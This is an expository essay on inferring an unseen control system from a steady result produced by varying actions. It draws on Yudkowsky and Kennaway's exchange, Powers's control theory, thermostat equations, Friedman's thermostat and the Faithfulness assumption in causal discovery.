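# Inferring a control system inside a black box from steady results and varying actions

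## The thermostat, the driver and the chess player

A control system, or controller, senses some quantity and uses a source of energy to hold it at or near a set value while other influences push it away. A room thermostat does this with temperature, and a car's cruise control does it with speed. Living things also control. Richard Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a book on how to study behaviour as control, gives the example of a person sipping tea, who brings the cup to the lips every time although it weighs less after each sip. A black box is a system whose inside is hidden, so an observer can see only what goes in and what comes out.

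An observer may have reason to conclude that a black box contains a controller if some result stays the same while the actions that produce it keep changing. Suppose a house stays at 20°C all winter, although the boiler runs for two hours on one day and fourteen on another. A visitor can guess that the house has a thermostat without ever seeing it.

The idea goes back at least to 1890, when the psychologist William James compared iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. In Marken's retelling, a card in front of the magnet stops the filings for good, but Romeo goes round or over a wall to reach Juliet. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed". He could not explain how a future end shapes what Romeo does now. Marken says that control theory, which came from engineering, supplies the mechanism.

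### Knowing the end without the steps

The version of the inference examined here comes from an exchange under an online essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, asked what a person predicts by believing that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than "Mr. G", an imaginary lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either man, the one that looks best to him. He can still predict the kind of position in which the game will end. He thinks a win for Kasparov is more likely than a draw or a win for Mr. G, and a Kasparov loss would be evidence against his belief.

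Yudkowsky's other case is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. At each junction he cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or drive straight on, but he is sure enough of the destination to get into the car. He would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. He found this odd because prediction usually works by running a model forward from the present, step by step. Sometimes a formula allows a shortcut, as with a coin that starts at heads, turns over once a minute and so will show heads after a hundred minutes. But that formula also gives the face at every minute in between. By contrast, Yudkowsky knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there, which is enough to predict the destination but not the turns along the way.

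Richard Kennaway replied bluntly in the comments that Yudkowsky needed to learn control theory and that there was nothing strange here. *Richard Kennaway*, a profile from the International Association for Perceptual Control Theory, describes him as a research fellow in computing sciences at the University of East Anglia and a collaborator of William Powers, who applied control theory to behaviour. His counterexample was a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people and machines are giving off heat in the room. At best you can say that the heating will run more at night than by day, and less when the room is full of computers.

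Kennaway held that the drive and the chess game have the same structure. In both, the actions are unpredictable because each one is whatever works in circumstances that are themselves unpredictable. The result is predictable because the system selects its actions to produce it. He wrote that we can tell there is a control system inside even a black box from the fact that "the result is consistent while the actions vary".

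Another commenter objected that Kennaway was only repeating Yudkowsky's point. The objection is partly right, since both hold that you can know the outcome without knowing the actions that lead to it. But Yudkowsky treated this as a sign of intelligence or, more broadly, of what he called optimization processes, in which he included natural selection. Kennaway denied that his thermostat was intelligent or optimised anything. If Kennaway is right, the pattern is evidence of a control system, which is much more common than a mind.

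### Two inferences in one exchange

The exchange mixes two inferences that need different evidence. In one, we predict a result from a known goal and a known ability. For example, the friend wants to reach the airport and can drive there, so the car will arrive. The puzzle in Yudkowsky's essay is of this kind, and so is most of Kennaway's comment. Kennaway adds the example of a meeting that readers of the blog Overcoming Bias had announced for the previous Saturday. He had not heard how it went, and he did not know where the participants lived or how they would travel. Several had said they would be there, and from that alone he predicted that the meeting had taken place and that most of them had turned up.

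The inference in the black-box sentence goes the other way, from a steady result to an unseen controller, and the observer may begin with no idea of any goal. The prediction does not guarantee this reverse inference, because even if every working controller produces a steady result, other things might too. A commenter on the same page pointed out that a pinball drops into the same hole by paths that nobody can calculate. Kennaway argues for the prediction at length but gives the reverse inference a single sentence.

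In practice people often use both, one after the other. Kasparov has consistently beaten other masters with different moves each game, which shows that he can beat them, and Kennaway says we can then predict that he will. Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008) describes the same procedure for an alien mind. An observer uses part of the evidence to infer the alien's goals, then uses those goals to predict its later achievements. If aliens make cheesecakes at many different times and places, for example, the observer can infer that they presumably like cheesecake.

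In the same essay, Yudkowsky asks whether one could recognise intelligence without any guess about its goal. He imagines finding a machine on another planet, with superconducting cables and meshed gears, and not knowing what it is for. He thinks an observer could still recognise design, because meshed gears solve a problem (moving force from one place to another) that comes up under many different goals. Kennaway's observer is in the opposite position, able to watch the result but not inspect the parts. Both observers have to assume some order in the goal. Yudkowsky concedes that a mind whose goals were pure noise would leave nothing to recognise. The black-box inference has the same limitation. If someone reset a thermostat at random every minute, the room would hold no steady temperature, and an observer looking for one would miss a controller that was working perfectly.

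### The parts of a control loop

Control theory describes a thermostat with six quantities. The controller keeps the controlled variable, P, near a set value called the reference, R. The error, E, is R − P. The error drives the action, O, and the gain, k, is the amount of action per unit of error. The disturbance, D, is everything else that affects the controlled variable.

P is the quantity as the controller senses it, which can differ from the quantity an onlooker has in mind. Kennaway's later post *Without models* includes an exercise on this. A thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21. It is 10 degrees outside, and somebody places a candle close enough to keep the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat controls the temperature of its own sensor as well as before, keeping it between 20 and 21, while the rest of the room drops to about 15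 or 16.

These quantities form a loop, because the action changes P, and P changes the action through the error. Marken stresses that the feedback must be negative, so that an error leads to action that reduces it. A thermostat with its wires crossed has all the same parts, but it heats a room that is already too warm and so does not control the temperature. Marken also places the reference inside the system, whereas an older tradition, which began after the Second World War with tasks such as flying aeroplanes, placed it in the environment. The placement matters a good deal to an outside observer, because they cannot directly observe a reference inside the driver's head.

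| Part | Thermostat | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable (P) | Temperature at the sensor | Remaining journey, as the driver judges it | State of the game, as Kasparov judges it |
| Reference (R) | 20°C | No journey left, in time for the flight | A won position |
| Error (E) | Degrees below or above 20 | Journey still to go | How far the position is from a win |
| Action (O) | Heat supplied | Turns, speed | Moves |
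| Disturbance (D) | Weather, people, machines | Traffic, closed roads | Mr. G's moves |
| Gain (k) | Heat per degree of error | How strongly the driver corrects | No clear counterpart |

The three cases seem to correspond less closely than Kennaway claimed when he called them isomorphic, meaning that they match part for part. Distance from the airport doesn't work well as the driver's P, although it is the obvious candidate and Marken similarly treats Romeo as controlling his distance from Juliet. A driver will head away from the airport for ten minutes to reach a motorway, and a rule that only acted to shrink the distance would never do so. Remaining journey time works better, though the driver can only judge it by knowing the roads. The car also arrives only once, so getting to the airport resembles the thermostat less than keeping the car in its lane does, where the driver holds one quantity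 steady for the whole trip.

Chess is a worse fit. A game has a single final result, and nothing needs to stay constant before it, so the steadiness shows up only over many games. The disturbance also responds to the player. Mr. G studies Kasparov's moves and looks for the reply that will hurt him most, whereas cold weather doesn't respond to the thermostat. This makes the black-box inference harder. Mr. G's moves vary as much as Kasparov's, and if he always loses, his result is just as consistent. An observer who saw only their games and did not know the aim of chess could not tell which of the two was steering towards that ending. Watching each man play other opponents would help, because Kasparov would keep winning, while Mr. G would start to beat weaker players.

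### One loop in numbers

The thermostat fits well enough to calculate with. Take 20°C as the set temperature and measure everything in degrees, as a deviation from it, so that R = 0. Let D be how far from 20°C the room would settle with the heating off, and let O be the number of degrees that the heating adds. Then:

P = O + D

O = k(R − P)

The top equation describes the room and the bottom one describes the controller. Marken's equations also contain multipliers for the sensor and for the path from the action to the controlled variable, and setting those to 1 gives the pair above. Both equations hold at once, so one has to solve them together:

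P = (kR + D) / (1 + k)

O = k(R − D) / (1 + k)

With R = 0 and a gain of 19, P is one twentieth of D. On a cold night D is −10, so the unheated room would settle at 10°C. The heating adds 9.5 degrees, and the room settles at P = −0.5, or 19.5°C. On a milder night D is −4, the heating adds 3.8 degrees, and the room settles at P = −0.2, or 19.8°C. Between the two nights the disturbance changed by 6 degrees and the action by 5.7, but the room temperature changed by only 0.3.

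The room never quite reaches 20°C because this kind of controller produces heat only in response to error. At exactly 20°C the heat would stop and the room would cool. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models*, a philosophy of science paper, similarly says that the feedback loop of a governor, a device that regulates an engine's speed, cannot hold a system at a precise setpoint. A higher gain shrinks the shortfall but doesn't remove it. At k = 99, the room is still 0.1 degrees short on the cold night.

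Real controllers respond gradually, and Marken notes that the higher the gain, the slower the response has to be. If we calculate the loop one step at a time and let the heating respond in full, an error of 10 degrees calls for 190 degrees of heat, which produces an enormous error in the opposite direction, and the swings keep growing. Suppose instead that the heating moves only one fortieth of the way, at each step, towards the output that the current error calls for. Starting from zero on the cold night, its output rises to 4.75 degrees, then about 7.1, then 8.3, and approaches 9.5. Over the same steps the room goes from −10 to −5.25, −2.9 and −1.7, and approaches −0.5.

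An ordinary thermostat is cruder than this, since it can only switch the heating on or off. The share of time that the heating runs then plays the part of O, and the temperature wavers within a narrow band. There are also limits to what any heater can do. If the unheated room would settle 5 degrees above the set temperature, the equations call for an output of −4.75, which means cooling, and a device that can only heat will leave the room at 25°C. Kennaway gives the same example of failure, along with a cruise control on a steep enough downhill slope. (He also argues there that a controller need not contain any model of its surroundings, and this one plainly has nothing in it beyond a multiplication.)

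These numbers illustrate Yudkowsky's puzzle. Someone who knows only that D lies between −10 and 0 can predict the heating no more precisely than between 0 and 9.5, but can predict the room temperature to within half a degree. The example also shows that Kennaway overstated the point in writing that running a model forward "does not work at all for any control system". It works for anyone who knows the gain and the disturbance, and Kennaway built a simulated walking robot out of such controllers. The person in the room can't run the model forward because they don't know the weather in advance.

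An observer who has to work backwards sees only a heat output of 9.5 with the room at 19.5°C on one night, and an output of 3.8 with the room at 19.8°C on another. The observer can't see the reference, the error or the gain, or even whether the box contains a controller.

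## Why a steady result and varying actions point to a controller

Kennaway's sentence about the black box leaves most of its argument unstated. For a heated house in winter, the full argument has four premises:

1. If the heating had run at the same rate every day, the indoor temperature would have varied.
2. The heating affects the indoor temperature.
3. The heating ran at different rates on different days.
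4. The indoor temperature hardly varied.

The heating therefore offset whatever else was warming or cooling the house, running harder when the house was losing more heat. This match could be luck on any one day, but if it goes on all winter, something presumably links the heating to the heat loss, as a thermostat would.

### Dropping the premises one at a time

If the first premise is false, the temperature would have stayed the same anyway. A deep cellar, for example, may stay at 12°C in every season with nobody tending it, in which case there is no controller to look for.

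The second premise requires the actions to vary in a way that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. A driver may hum a different tune on every trip and always reach the airport, but the humming doesn't count because it doesn't affect where the car goes. A less obvious case is someone who switches on a lamp with the left hand one day and the right hand the next. The hand does move the switch, but either hand moves it equally well, so changing hands doesn't compensate for anything.

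Suppose the third premise is false, so that the heating ran at a constant rate and the house still stayed at 20°C through cold and mild weather. Something else, such as very thick insulation, must then have shielded the house from the weather. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives the example of a nail, which can hold an object still against a push. He doesn't count the nail as a control system because it has no source of energy.

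Without protection such as insulation, a regulator needs more than one action to keep a result steady. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an explanation of a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, explains that a regulator that reacts the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results. Suppose a house faces 16 kinds of weather and its boiler has four settings. At least one setting must serve four or more kinds of weather, so the house will have at least four different temperatures. Insulation reduces the number of settings needed, and Ashby's principle includes it as a separate factor called "buffering".

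If the fourth premise is false, and the indoor temperature varied about as much as the weather would have made it vary, then there is no steady result to explain with a controller, and a boiler on a faulty timer could have produced the same record.

The premises overlap, so an observer who can't see everything can infer some of what they missed. Someone who knows that the heating affects the house, and sees the heating vary while the temperature stays steady, can infer that something else was offsetting the changes in heating, even if they didn't watch the weather. Another observer may know only that the house would have got much colder in January under constant heating, and that it didn't. If nothing but the heating could have made up the difference, they can infer that the boiler worked harder in January without having observed it. Kennaway's sentence describes the first observer, who sees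 the actions and the result.

### Powers's pigeon and rat

The argument is older than Kennaway's comment. Powers published *Feedback: Beyond Behaviorism* in *Science* in 1973 and reprinted it in *Living Control Systems* (1989), a volume of his selected papers. In it, he argued against behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour as responses to stimuli.

One of his examples is a pigeon that has learned to walk in a figure of eight. The trainer sees the same figure every time, but the pigeon puts its feet in different places on each pass. If someone tips the cage, the steps change even more while the figure stays the same. Another is a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on. The rat moves right if it is to the left of the lever, and left if it is to the right. It lifts its paw if the paw is beside the lever, and pushes down if the paw is already on it.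 The same light is therefore followed by opposite movements, but the lever goes down each time.

Powers concluded that "consistent behavior patterns are created by variable acts", and that the patterns generally repeat only because the acts change. He meant that without those particular variations the rat would often miss the lever. Marken writes in his foreword to the collection that earlier psychologists had noticed the variability, but most attributed it to statistical noise. He adds that the results would have repeated only by chance if the actions hadn't varied.

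Powers's claim holds only for variation that offsets a difference in circumstances. A rat that pressed with its left paw on one trial and its right on the next, from the same spot, would be like the person with the lamp. The rat's direction of movement depends on where it starts, which is evidence that the variation offsets a difference in starting position.

### How closely the actions must follow the disturbances

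For a room, we can calculate how close the match has to be. As before, P = O + D, where O is the heating's contribution and D is the disturbance. By a standard rule for sums:

Var(P) = Var(O) + Var(D) + 2Cov(O, D)

The variance, Var, is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The covariance, Cov, is negative if one quantity tends to be high when the other is low.

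Suppose first that the heating has nothing to do with the weather. The covariance is then zero and the variances add. If the unheated room's temperature would have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the heating's effect on it has the same standard deviation, the heated room's temperature will have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1 degrees. Unrelated heating makes the room less steady than constant heating would. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) used the same calculation as a baseline in experiments where a person used a handle to hold a cursor steady on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down. He compared how much the cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the handle's movements and the computer's pushes were unrelated.

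For the room to be steadier than it would be under constant heating, the covariance has to be negative. Let ρ be the standard deviation of the result as a fraction of the disturbance's, with ρ below 1. Let s be the standard deviation of the action as a fraction of the disturbance's, and let r be the correlation between action and disturbance, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Dividing the equation through by Var(D) gives:

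ρ² = s² + 1 + 2rs

r = −(1 − ρ² + s²) / 2s

The observer may not know s, but there is a limit to how weak the correlation can be whatever s is. Since a square can't be negative, (s − √(1 − ρ²))² is at least zero. Multiplying this out shows that 1 − ρ² + s² is at least 2s√(1 − ρ²), and therefore:

r ≤ −√(1 − ρ²)

If the room would have varied by 5 degrees but varied by only 0.5, then ρ is 0.1 and the correlation r must be between −1 and −0.995. Since r can't go below −1, s must lie between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, so the heating must also have varied with a standard deviation between 4.5 and 5.5 degrees.

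A system that steadies the result less can match the disturbance less exactly. A heating system that halves the room's variation must still have an output whose correlation with the disturbance is −0.87 or stronger, while one that reduces the variation by a tenth needs about −0.44. The thermostat with a gain of 19 cut the effect of the weather to a twentieth, which requires a correlation of −0.999 or stronger. Its correlation was exactly −1, because the settled heat output was always 95% of the shortfall. In a simulation by Kennaway, the result varied 23.2 times less than the disturbance and the correlation was −0.999, which matches the limit given by the formula.

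The formula also holds with O and D swapped, which helps an observer who has no record of the weather. Suppose the heating varied by 5 degrees and the room by 0.5. Then the combined effect of everything else on the room must have had a correlation with the heating between −0.995 and −1. This calculation assumes that the heat reached the room. If the pipes ran to the garage instead, the observer would infer a large disturbance that never happened.

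### Could it be chance?

The limit on r follows from arithmetic alone, so it applies to any set of nights on which the temperature stayed steady, even if it did so by luck. To rule out luck, we need to work out how often heating unrelated to the weather would match it this well.

A correlation over two nights is not useful evidence, because any two quantities that both changed will have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. With four nights, if the heating and the weather are unrelated and both follow bell curves, the correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so the chance of −0.995 or lower is 1 in 400. With ten nights, that chance is less than 1 in 700 million.

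These figures assume that the nights are independent. Ten nights from a single cold spell are closer to one observation than to ten. The same problem affects Kennaway's simulations, where the disturbance changes smoothly and each sample is much like the one before. He found that beyond a certain point, sampling more often added no new information.

Researchers who infer causes from correlations commonly assume that separate causal influences won't cancel each other exactly. They justify this assumption, which they call Faithfulness, by saying that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Kennaway argues that control systems routinely break the assumption because their function is to cancel disturbances. But he and these researchers agree that lasting cancellation isn't luck. If we vary something that ought to move P, and P moves much less than it should, he writes, "something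 else must be happening" to counteract it.

### Several rides to the airport

Each ride to the airport ends in either arrival or failure to arrive, so it is easier to compare hypotheses about the driver than to calculate variances. Suppose an observer takes several rides and considers three hypotheses. The driver may choose a turn at random at every junction. He may have memorised one sequence of turns that leads from his own house to the airport, and follow it wherever he starts. Or he may be trying to reach the airport and choosing turns to get there. The table uses invented but plausible probabilities to show how the evidence adds up.

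| Hypothesis | Chance of arriving from the driver's house | Chance of arriving from a new starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Random turns | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One memorised sequence of turns | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Choosing turns to reach the airport | 95% | 95% |

If the observer starts out thinking all three explanations equally likely, a successful ride from the driver's house makes random turns 950 times less likely than either alternative. It doesn't help the observer distinguish the memorised sequence from the driver who is trying to reach the airport, since both had a 95% chance of success. Nine more successful rides from the same house would still leave these two equally likely.

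A ride from a friend's flat across town is much more informative. The memorised lefts and rights, started from the wrong place, would almost certainly lead somewhere else. If the car reaches the airport anyway, the odds are 950 to 1 that the driver is aiming for it rather than following the sequence. Another success from a third starting point raises the odds to 902,500 to 1. Even someone who at first thought the memorised sequence a thousand times more likely would now favour the goal-seeking driver by about 900 to 1. If the car then failed to reach the airport from another new starting point, the odds would fall by a factor of about 20, to roughly 45,000 to 1.

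Two rides from new places are better evidence of a controller than any number from the same house. Repeated rides from one house show that the result is reliable under one set of conditions, but a fixed series of turns could also produce that result. From a new starting place, the fixed series fails, and the driver has to take different turns to reach the same destination.

This observer had the airport in mind before the first ride. Someone with no destination in mind learns less from that ride. If the car stops at the airport, it has also stopped near a petrol station, next to a hotel and 20 miles east of where it began, and the driver might have been aiming at any of these. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a discussion thread on the website LessWrong, says that gravity, judged on one outcome, could pass for a process whose goal is to collect water in his basement. The remedy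 is to watch the same process in other situations and keep only the goals that fit every outcome. If the second ride starts east of the airport and also ends at the airport, the driver can't have been trying to go 20 miles east. After enough varied rides only a few goals remain, and the observer can use them to predict where the next ride will end.

### A chess player's record

In chess, the evidence is a record of wins and losses, like the one Kennaway cited for Kasparov. If two players are equal, each has an even chance of winning any game that isn't drawn, so ten such games can go in 1,024 equally likely ways. A given player wins exactly nine games in 10 of these outcomes and all ten games in 1, so the chance of winning at least nine is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

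One win is much weaker evidence. An equal player wins half of all decisive games, and a player who wins 90% of them wins only 1.8 times as often. So one win multiplies the odds that he is the stronger player rather than an equal one by 1.8. Nine wins and a loss multiply those odds by about 40.

The 1.1% figure holds only if the observer chose the player before looking at the results. If a lopsided score for either player would have impressed them, the chance doubles to 22/1024. And if 1,000 equally good players each play ten decisive games, about 11 of them should win at least nine by luck alone, so an observer who searches the results for a great player will probably find someone who looks like one.

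To infer from a good record that a player's moves offset his opponent's, we also need to know that fixed moves would have failed, as they would in chess. If Kasparov wrote down 40 moves before the game and played them whatever Mr. G did, he would soon lose a piece or reach an illegal move. So if he keeps winning, his moves must depend on Mr. G's.

As with the driver, the evidence is stronger when the circumstances differ more. If a chess player wins ten games with the same opening trap because his opponent falls for it every time, those games are little better evidence of his ability than one of them would be. Ten wins over opponents who play in different styles are much better evidence, because no single prepared line would have worked against them all.

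### Other explanations for the offsetting

This evidence shows only that when the disturbances changed, the actions changed in a way that offset them. The same record could arise without a controller, or with a controller somewhere other than where the observer thinks it is.

Suppose a boiler runs on a random timer, and a tenant opens the windows when the room gets too warm and shuts them when it gets too cold. Within limits, the room stays at 20°C while the boiler's output varies a lot. An observer who treats the boiler's heat as the action and the open windows as a disturbance will find a strong negative correlation between them and may conclude that the boiler has a thermostat. The room's controller is actually the tenant, but the observer can't use the formula to discover this, because O and D are interchangeable in it.

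An observer who looks only at successes can see this pattern even when there is no controller. Suppose the observer asks drivers in the airport car park how they got there. They all list different turns, yet all reached the airport. This would be true even if they had turned at random, because the drivers who ended up elsewhere aren't in the car park. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* treated the pinball that always drops into its hole as a similar case. He wrote that if gravity had a goal, it would be for everything to fall to earth, and we see that goal thwarted nearly all the time, so the pinball "happens to be a rare success".

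Selection can also enter through the definition of a behaviour. In a reply that Powers included in his collection, the psychologist William Baum objected that the distinction between acts and results was not new. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner already had the concept of an operant, a class of responses defined by their effect on the environment. But if a "lever press" is any movement that pushes the lever down, then every lever press ends with the lever down by definition, and this consistency is not evidence of a controller. Powers's rat example avoids this problem because each trial begins when the light comes on, so the observer can also count the trials in which the rat fails to press.

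A preset schedule can also produce a steady result through varying actions. A timer can turn the heating up every evening and down every morning, and if the nights are reliably colder than the days, the heating will match the weather even though the timer senses nothing. Similarly, a driver who had memorised a route from each of his friends' houses would do as well on the observer's rides as one who worked out the way, until he met a closed road or had to start from an unfamiliar address. In Powers's cursor experiments, the computer at first moved the cursor in a regular wave, and a critic suggested that people were memorising the wave. Powers switched to random disturbances, generated by a routine that would take 37,000 hours to repeat, and practised subjects still kept the cursor steady to within about 2% of its full range.

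The hardest alternative to rule out is a shared cause. Some heating systems have a thermometer on an outside wall and turn up the boiler when it gets cold outdoors, without measuring the temperature of any room. The cold both chills the house and makes the boiler work harder, so the two effects roughly cancel. Behaviourists explained the rat's behaviour in much the same way, holding that differences in its starting position supplied "cues" that adjusted its response to the light.

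Powers gave three reasons for rejecting the cues. First, the cues would have to adjust the movement by exactly the right amount, even though muscles tire and so don't always respond equally to the same nerve signal. Second, nobody had identified all the cues, and in many cases he couldn't see what the animal could be sensing other than the result itself. Third, animals also succeed in new situations, where they have had no chance to learn what the cues mean. Muscle fatigue seems to me the strongest reason to look for feedback, because it changes the effect of the action in a way that no cue from the lever's position would reveal.

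Kennaway adds that a system of this kind leaves every disturbance it doesn't sense unopposed. This limits how steady the result can be, but may not limit it severely. If the outdoor thermometer picked up 99% of the variance in the disturbance and the boiler offset that part perfectly, the remaining 1% would make the room vary by a tenth as much as it would under constant heating, or 0.5 degrees instead of the expected 5, as in the earlier example. An observer with only those figures couldn't tell the outdoor thermometer from a thermostat in the living room. A party of thirty guests would reveal the difference, because the outdoor thermometer wouldn't register their heat and the boiler would go on heating an overheated room. This confusion couldn't arise in Powers's cursor experiment, because the disturbance was a number inside the computer and the person at the handle could detect it only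 by watching the cursor move.

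## What control looks like in recorded data

In the examples so far, the observer already knew that heating warms a house and that cold weather cools it. An analyst with only a table of figures may look for causes by checking which columns rise and fall together. If the house has a good thermostat, this analyst may well conclude that the heating doesn't warm the house.

### Friedman's thermostat

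Economists illustrate this mistake with a story called "Friedman's thermostat". An analyst who has never heard of thermostats records how much oil a furnace burns each day, along with the outdoor and indoor temperatures. The furnace burns more oil on colder days, so oil use and outdoor temperature have a strong negative correlation. The indoor temperature hardly changes and correlates with neither. The analyst concludes that burning oil makes the weather colder but has no effect on the house. A colleague thinks the weather is more likely to be affecting the furnace, but agrees that the oil isn't warming the house, so they switch off the furnace to save money.

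The name refers to the economist Milton Friedman, though his own version has no analysts in it. *The Fed's Thermostat*, his 2003 newspaper article, compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and inflation after that to the temperature of the same room with a fairly good one. He credited the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with adjusting the money supply to offset changes in velocity, which is how often each dollar changes hands. The Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity was rising, between 1988 and 1997, and let money grow by 7.5% a year when velocity fell. Inflation stayed low throughout, so someone who compared only money growth and inflation might have concluded that money has little effect on prices, the opposite of what Friedman believed.

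The argument behind the story is older than the article, and Kareken and Solow had used it against Friedman. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, credits them with pointing out in 1963 that there would be no correlation between changes in money and economic activity under a perfectly successful monetary policy.

Peston then asked what imperfect policies would look like, using a small model of an economy. In its simplest version, half of this year's deviation from normal output carries over to next year, the government's response adds to it, and so does a random shock with a variance of 1. With P for output, O for the government's response, D for the shock and k for the gain:

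P(next year) = 0.5 × P(this year) + O(this year) + D(next year)

O(this year) = −k × P(this year)

The table shows what happens at several gains.

| Gain (k) | Variance of output | Correlation between the response and next year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no policy) | 1.33 | None, as the response never varies |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | +0.25 |
| 1.25 | 2.29 | +0.75 |

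The best policy has a gain of 0.5, and its correlation with the output it affects is zero. Gains of 0.25 and 0.75 steady the economy equally well, but their correlations have opposite signs. A gain of 1.25 overcorrects so badly that it is worse than no policy, yet its correlation is positive, like that of the helpful policy with a gain of 0.75. Peston concluded that this correlation "throws no light on the effectiveness of policy". In the table, the economy is steadier when the correlation is closer to zero, but he warned that such simple relationships don't hold in more complicated models.

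### Correlations inside a simulated controller

Kennaway took the problem further by simulating controllers and recording every quantity in the loop. The simplest one has these equations:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

In the first equation, the error sets how fast the heat output changes, so the output keeps rising or falling until the error is gone. Engineers call this an integrating controller. It has no lasting shortfall, unlike the thermostat in the first section, where the error set the amount of heat itself.

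Kennaway held R at 0 and set the gain to 100, so the controller settled in about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance varied smoothly and at random over about one second, slowly enough for the controller to keep up easily. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between the action and the result was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The disturbance also directly affects the result, but their correlation was only 0.043. The action and the disturbance have no direct link, because the controller never senses the disturbance, yet their correlation was the −0.999 mentioned in the previous section.

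The correlation of 0.002 follows from the controller's equation. With R at 0, P is proportional to how fast O is changing. When the heating is high, it may be rising or falling, so the analyst can't tell from its level whether the room is slightly too cold or slightly too warm. O × dO/dt is the rate of change of O²/2, so its average over a run is the total change in O²/2 divided by the length of the run. This average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, provided that O stays within limits. Kennaway proves that, under mild conditions, the correlation between any smooth quantity and its rate of change also tends to zero.

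The correlation of 0.043 between P and D is a real trace of the disturbance, though he treats it as zero too, because unrelated signals in his simulations often had correlations of that size by chance. Since P = O + D, the variance of P is its covariance with O plus its covariance with D. The covariance with O is nearly zero, so the covariance with D must nearly equal the variance of P. Dividing by both standard deviations gives a correlation nearly equal to the standard deviation of P over that of D. This ratio was 1/23.2, or 0.043, in this simulation, and it shrinks as control improves.

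Not every control system produces these near-zero correlations. For the thermostat in the first section, heating was always exactly −19 times the room's deviation from 20°C, a correlation of −1. An analyst would have trouble seeing this in practice, because a room that would vary by 5 degrees from night to night without heating varies by only 0.25 degrees with it. A thermometer with a random error of 1 degree would weaken the correlation to about −0.24. The sign is also misleading, since heating is highest on the nights when the room is slightly colder, as if the heating were cooling it.

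In another of Kennaway's simulations, the output is again proportional to the error, but its effects build up over time in the environment, and the reference varies. The output depends only on the reference and the result, but its correlation is 0.034 with the reference and −0.041 with the result.

### The Faithfulness assumption

The field of causal discovery tries to infer causes from data of this kind. Its standard methods represent causes as a graph without loops, in which an arrow runs from each variable to each variable it directly affects. They also make two assumptions about how the graph relates to the data.

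Under the Markov condition, the unrecorded influences on each variable are independent of one another, so every correlation in the data comes from the arrows. Faithfulness is roughly the converse assumption, that no correlation is zero unless the graph and the Markov condition force it to be. This includes conditional correlations, which are measured only across cases where certain other variables have the same value. Kennaway sums up Faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". For example, if an arrow runs from x to y and there are no other variables, x and y must be correlated.

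Under the faithfulness assumption, a researcher who finds no correlation between two variables concludes that neither directly affects the other. In Kennaway's first simulation, this rule removes the links between heating and room temperature and between weather and room temperature. The only link left is between heating and weather, where there is no direct causation. Friedman's analysts reached the same conclusion without software.

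Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation between causal effects. Suppose x raises z by 0.6 directly, but also raises y by 0.8, and each unit of y lowers z by 0.75. The indirect effect is −0.6, which cancels the direct effect, so x and z have no correlation. If the three numbers were drawn at random, the chance of exact cancellation would be zero. But a controller adjusts its output until the effects cancel, so Kennaway calls its violations of Faithfulness robust. Collecting more data or slightly changing the controller's settings doesn't make the missing correlations appear.

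His controllers also break the rule against loops. Some methods allow loops, but Kennaway examined several that had appeared by 2013 and found that each made some other assumption that ruled out his controllers. For one, the recommended practice is to take measurements far enough apart for all temporary effects to die away. He thinks this destroys the only useful evidence. His example is a capacitor, an electrical component that stores charge. The current through a capacitor is proportional to how fast the voltage across it changes, so the two have zero correlation over a long run even if the voltage is fully responsible for the current. If they are sampled rapidly, plotting one against the other gives smooth curves that reveal a connection. If the voltage varies at random and the samples are too far apart, the plot is a shapeless cloud, and no statistical measure will find the link.

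The capacitor isn't a controller, since nothing in it cancels anything else, so a missing correlation is weak evidence of control by itself. Grouping data can also remove a correlation. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) gives an example where aspirin cures an early headache and a much later headache keeps the person off work. If a researcher records both headaches as one variable, aspirin affects headaches and headaches affect absence, but aspirin and absence are unrelated. A standard program can then draw an arrow that runs backwards in time. So the observer of a black box can't learn much from a missing correlation without some reason to expect the heating to affect the room.

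### Moving references and fast disturbances

So far, the reference has mostly stayed the same. In Kennaway's second simulation, the reference varied as much as the disturbance but independently of it, as if someone kept turning the thermostat's dial. The correlations changed a great deal.

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Reference fixed | Reference varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and result | Yes | 0.002 | 0.718 |
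| Disturbance and result | Yes | 0.043 | −0.031 |
| Action and error | Yes | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Action and disturbance | No | −0.999 | −0.718 |
| Reference and result | No | None, as the reference never varies | 0.998 |

The controller still made the result follow the reference almost perfectly, which required the action to stay close to R − D. Since R and D varied equally and independently, each accounted for half of the action's variance, so the action's correlation was about 0.71 with R and −0.71 with D. The action had no correlation with the error, even though the error was the only thing driving it.

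An analyst with these figures would correctly conclude that heating and room temperature are related. But the room temperature is no longer steady, so an observer looking for a steady result and varying actions would find only the varying actions. With a house, the observer could record the dial setting each day and see that the temperature stays close to it, but this isn't possible with a person or an animal, which has no dial to read.

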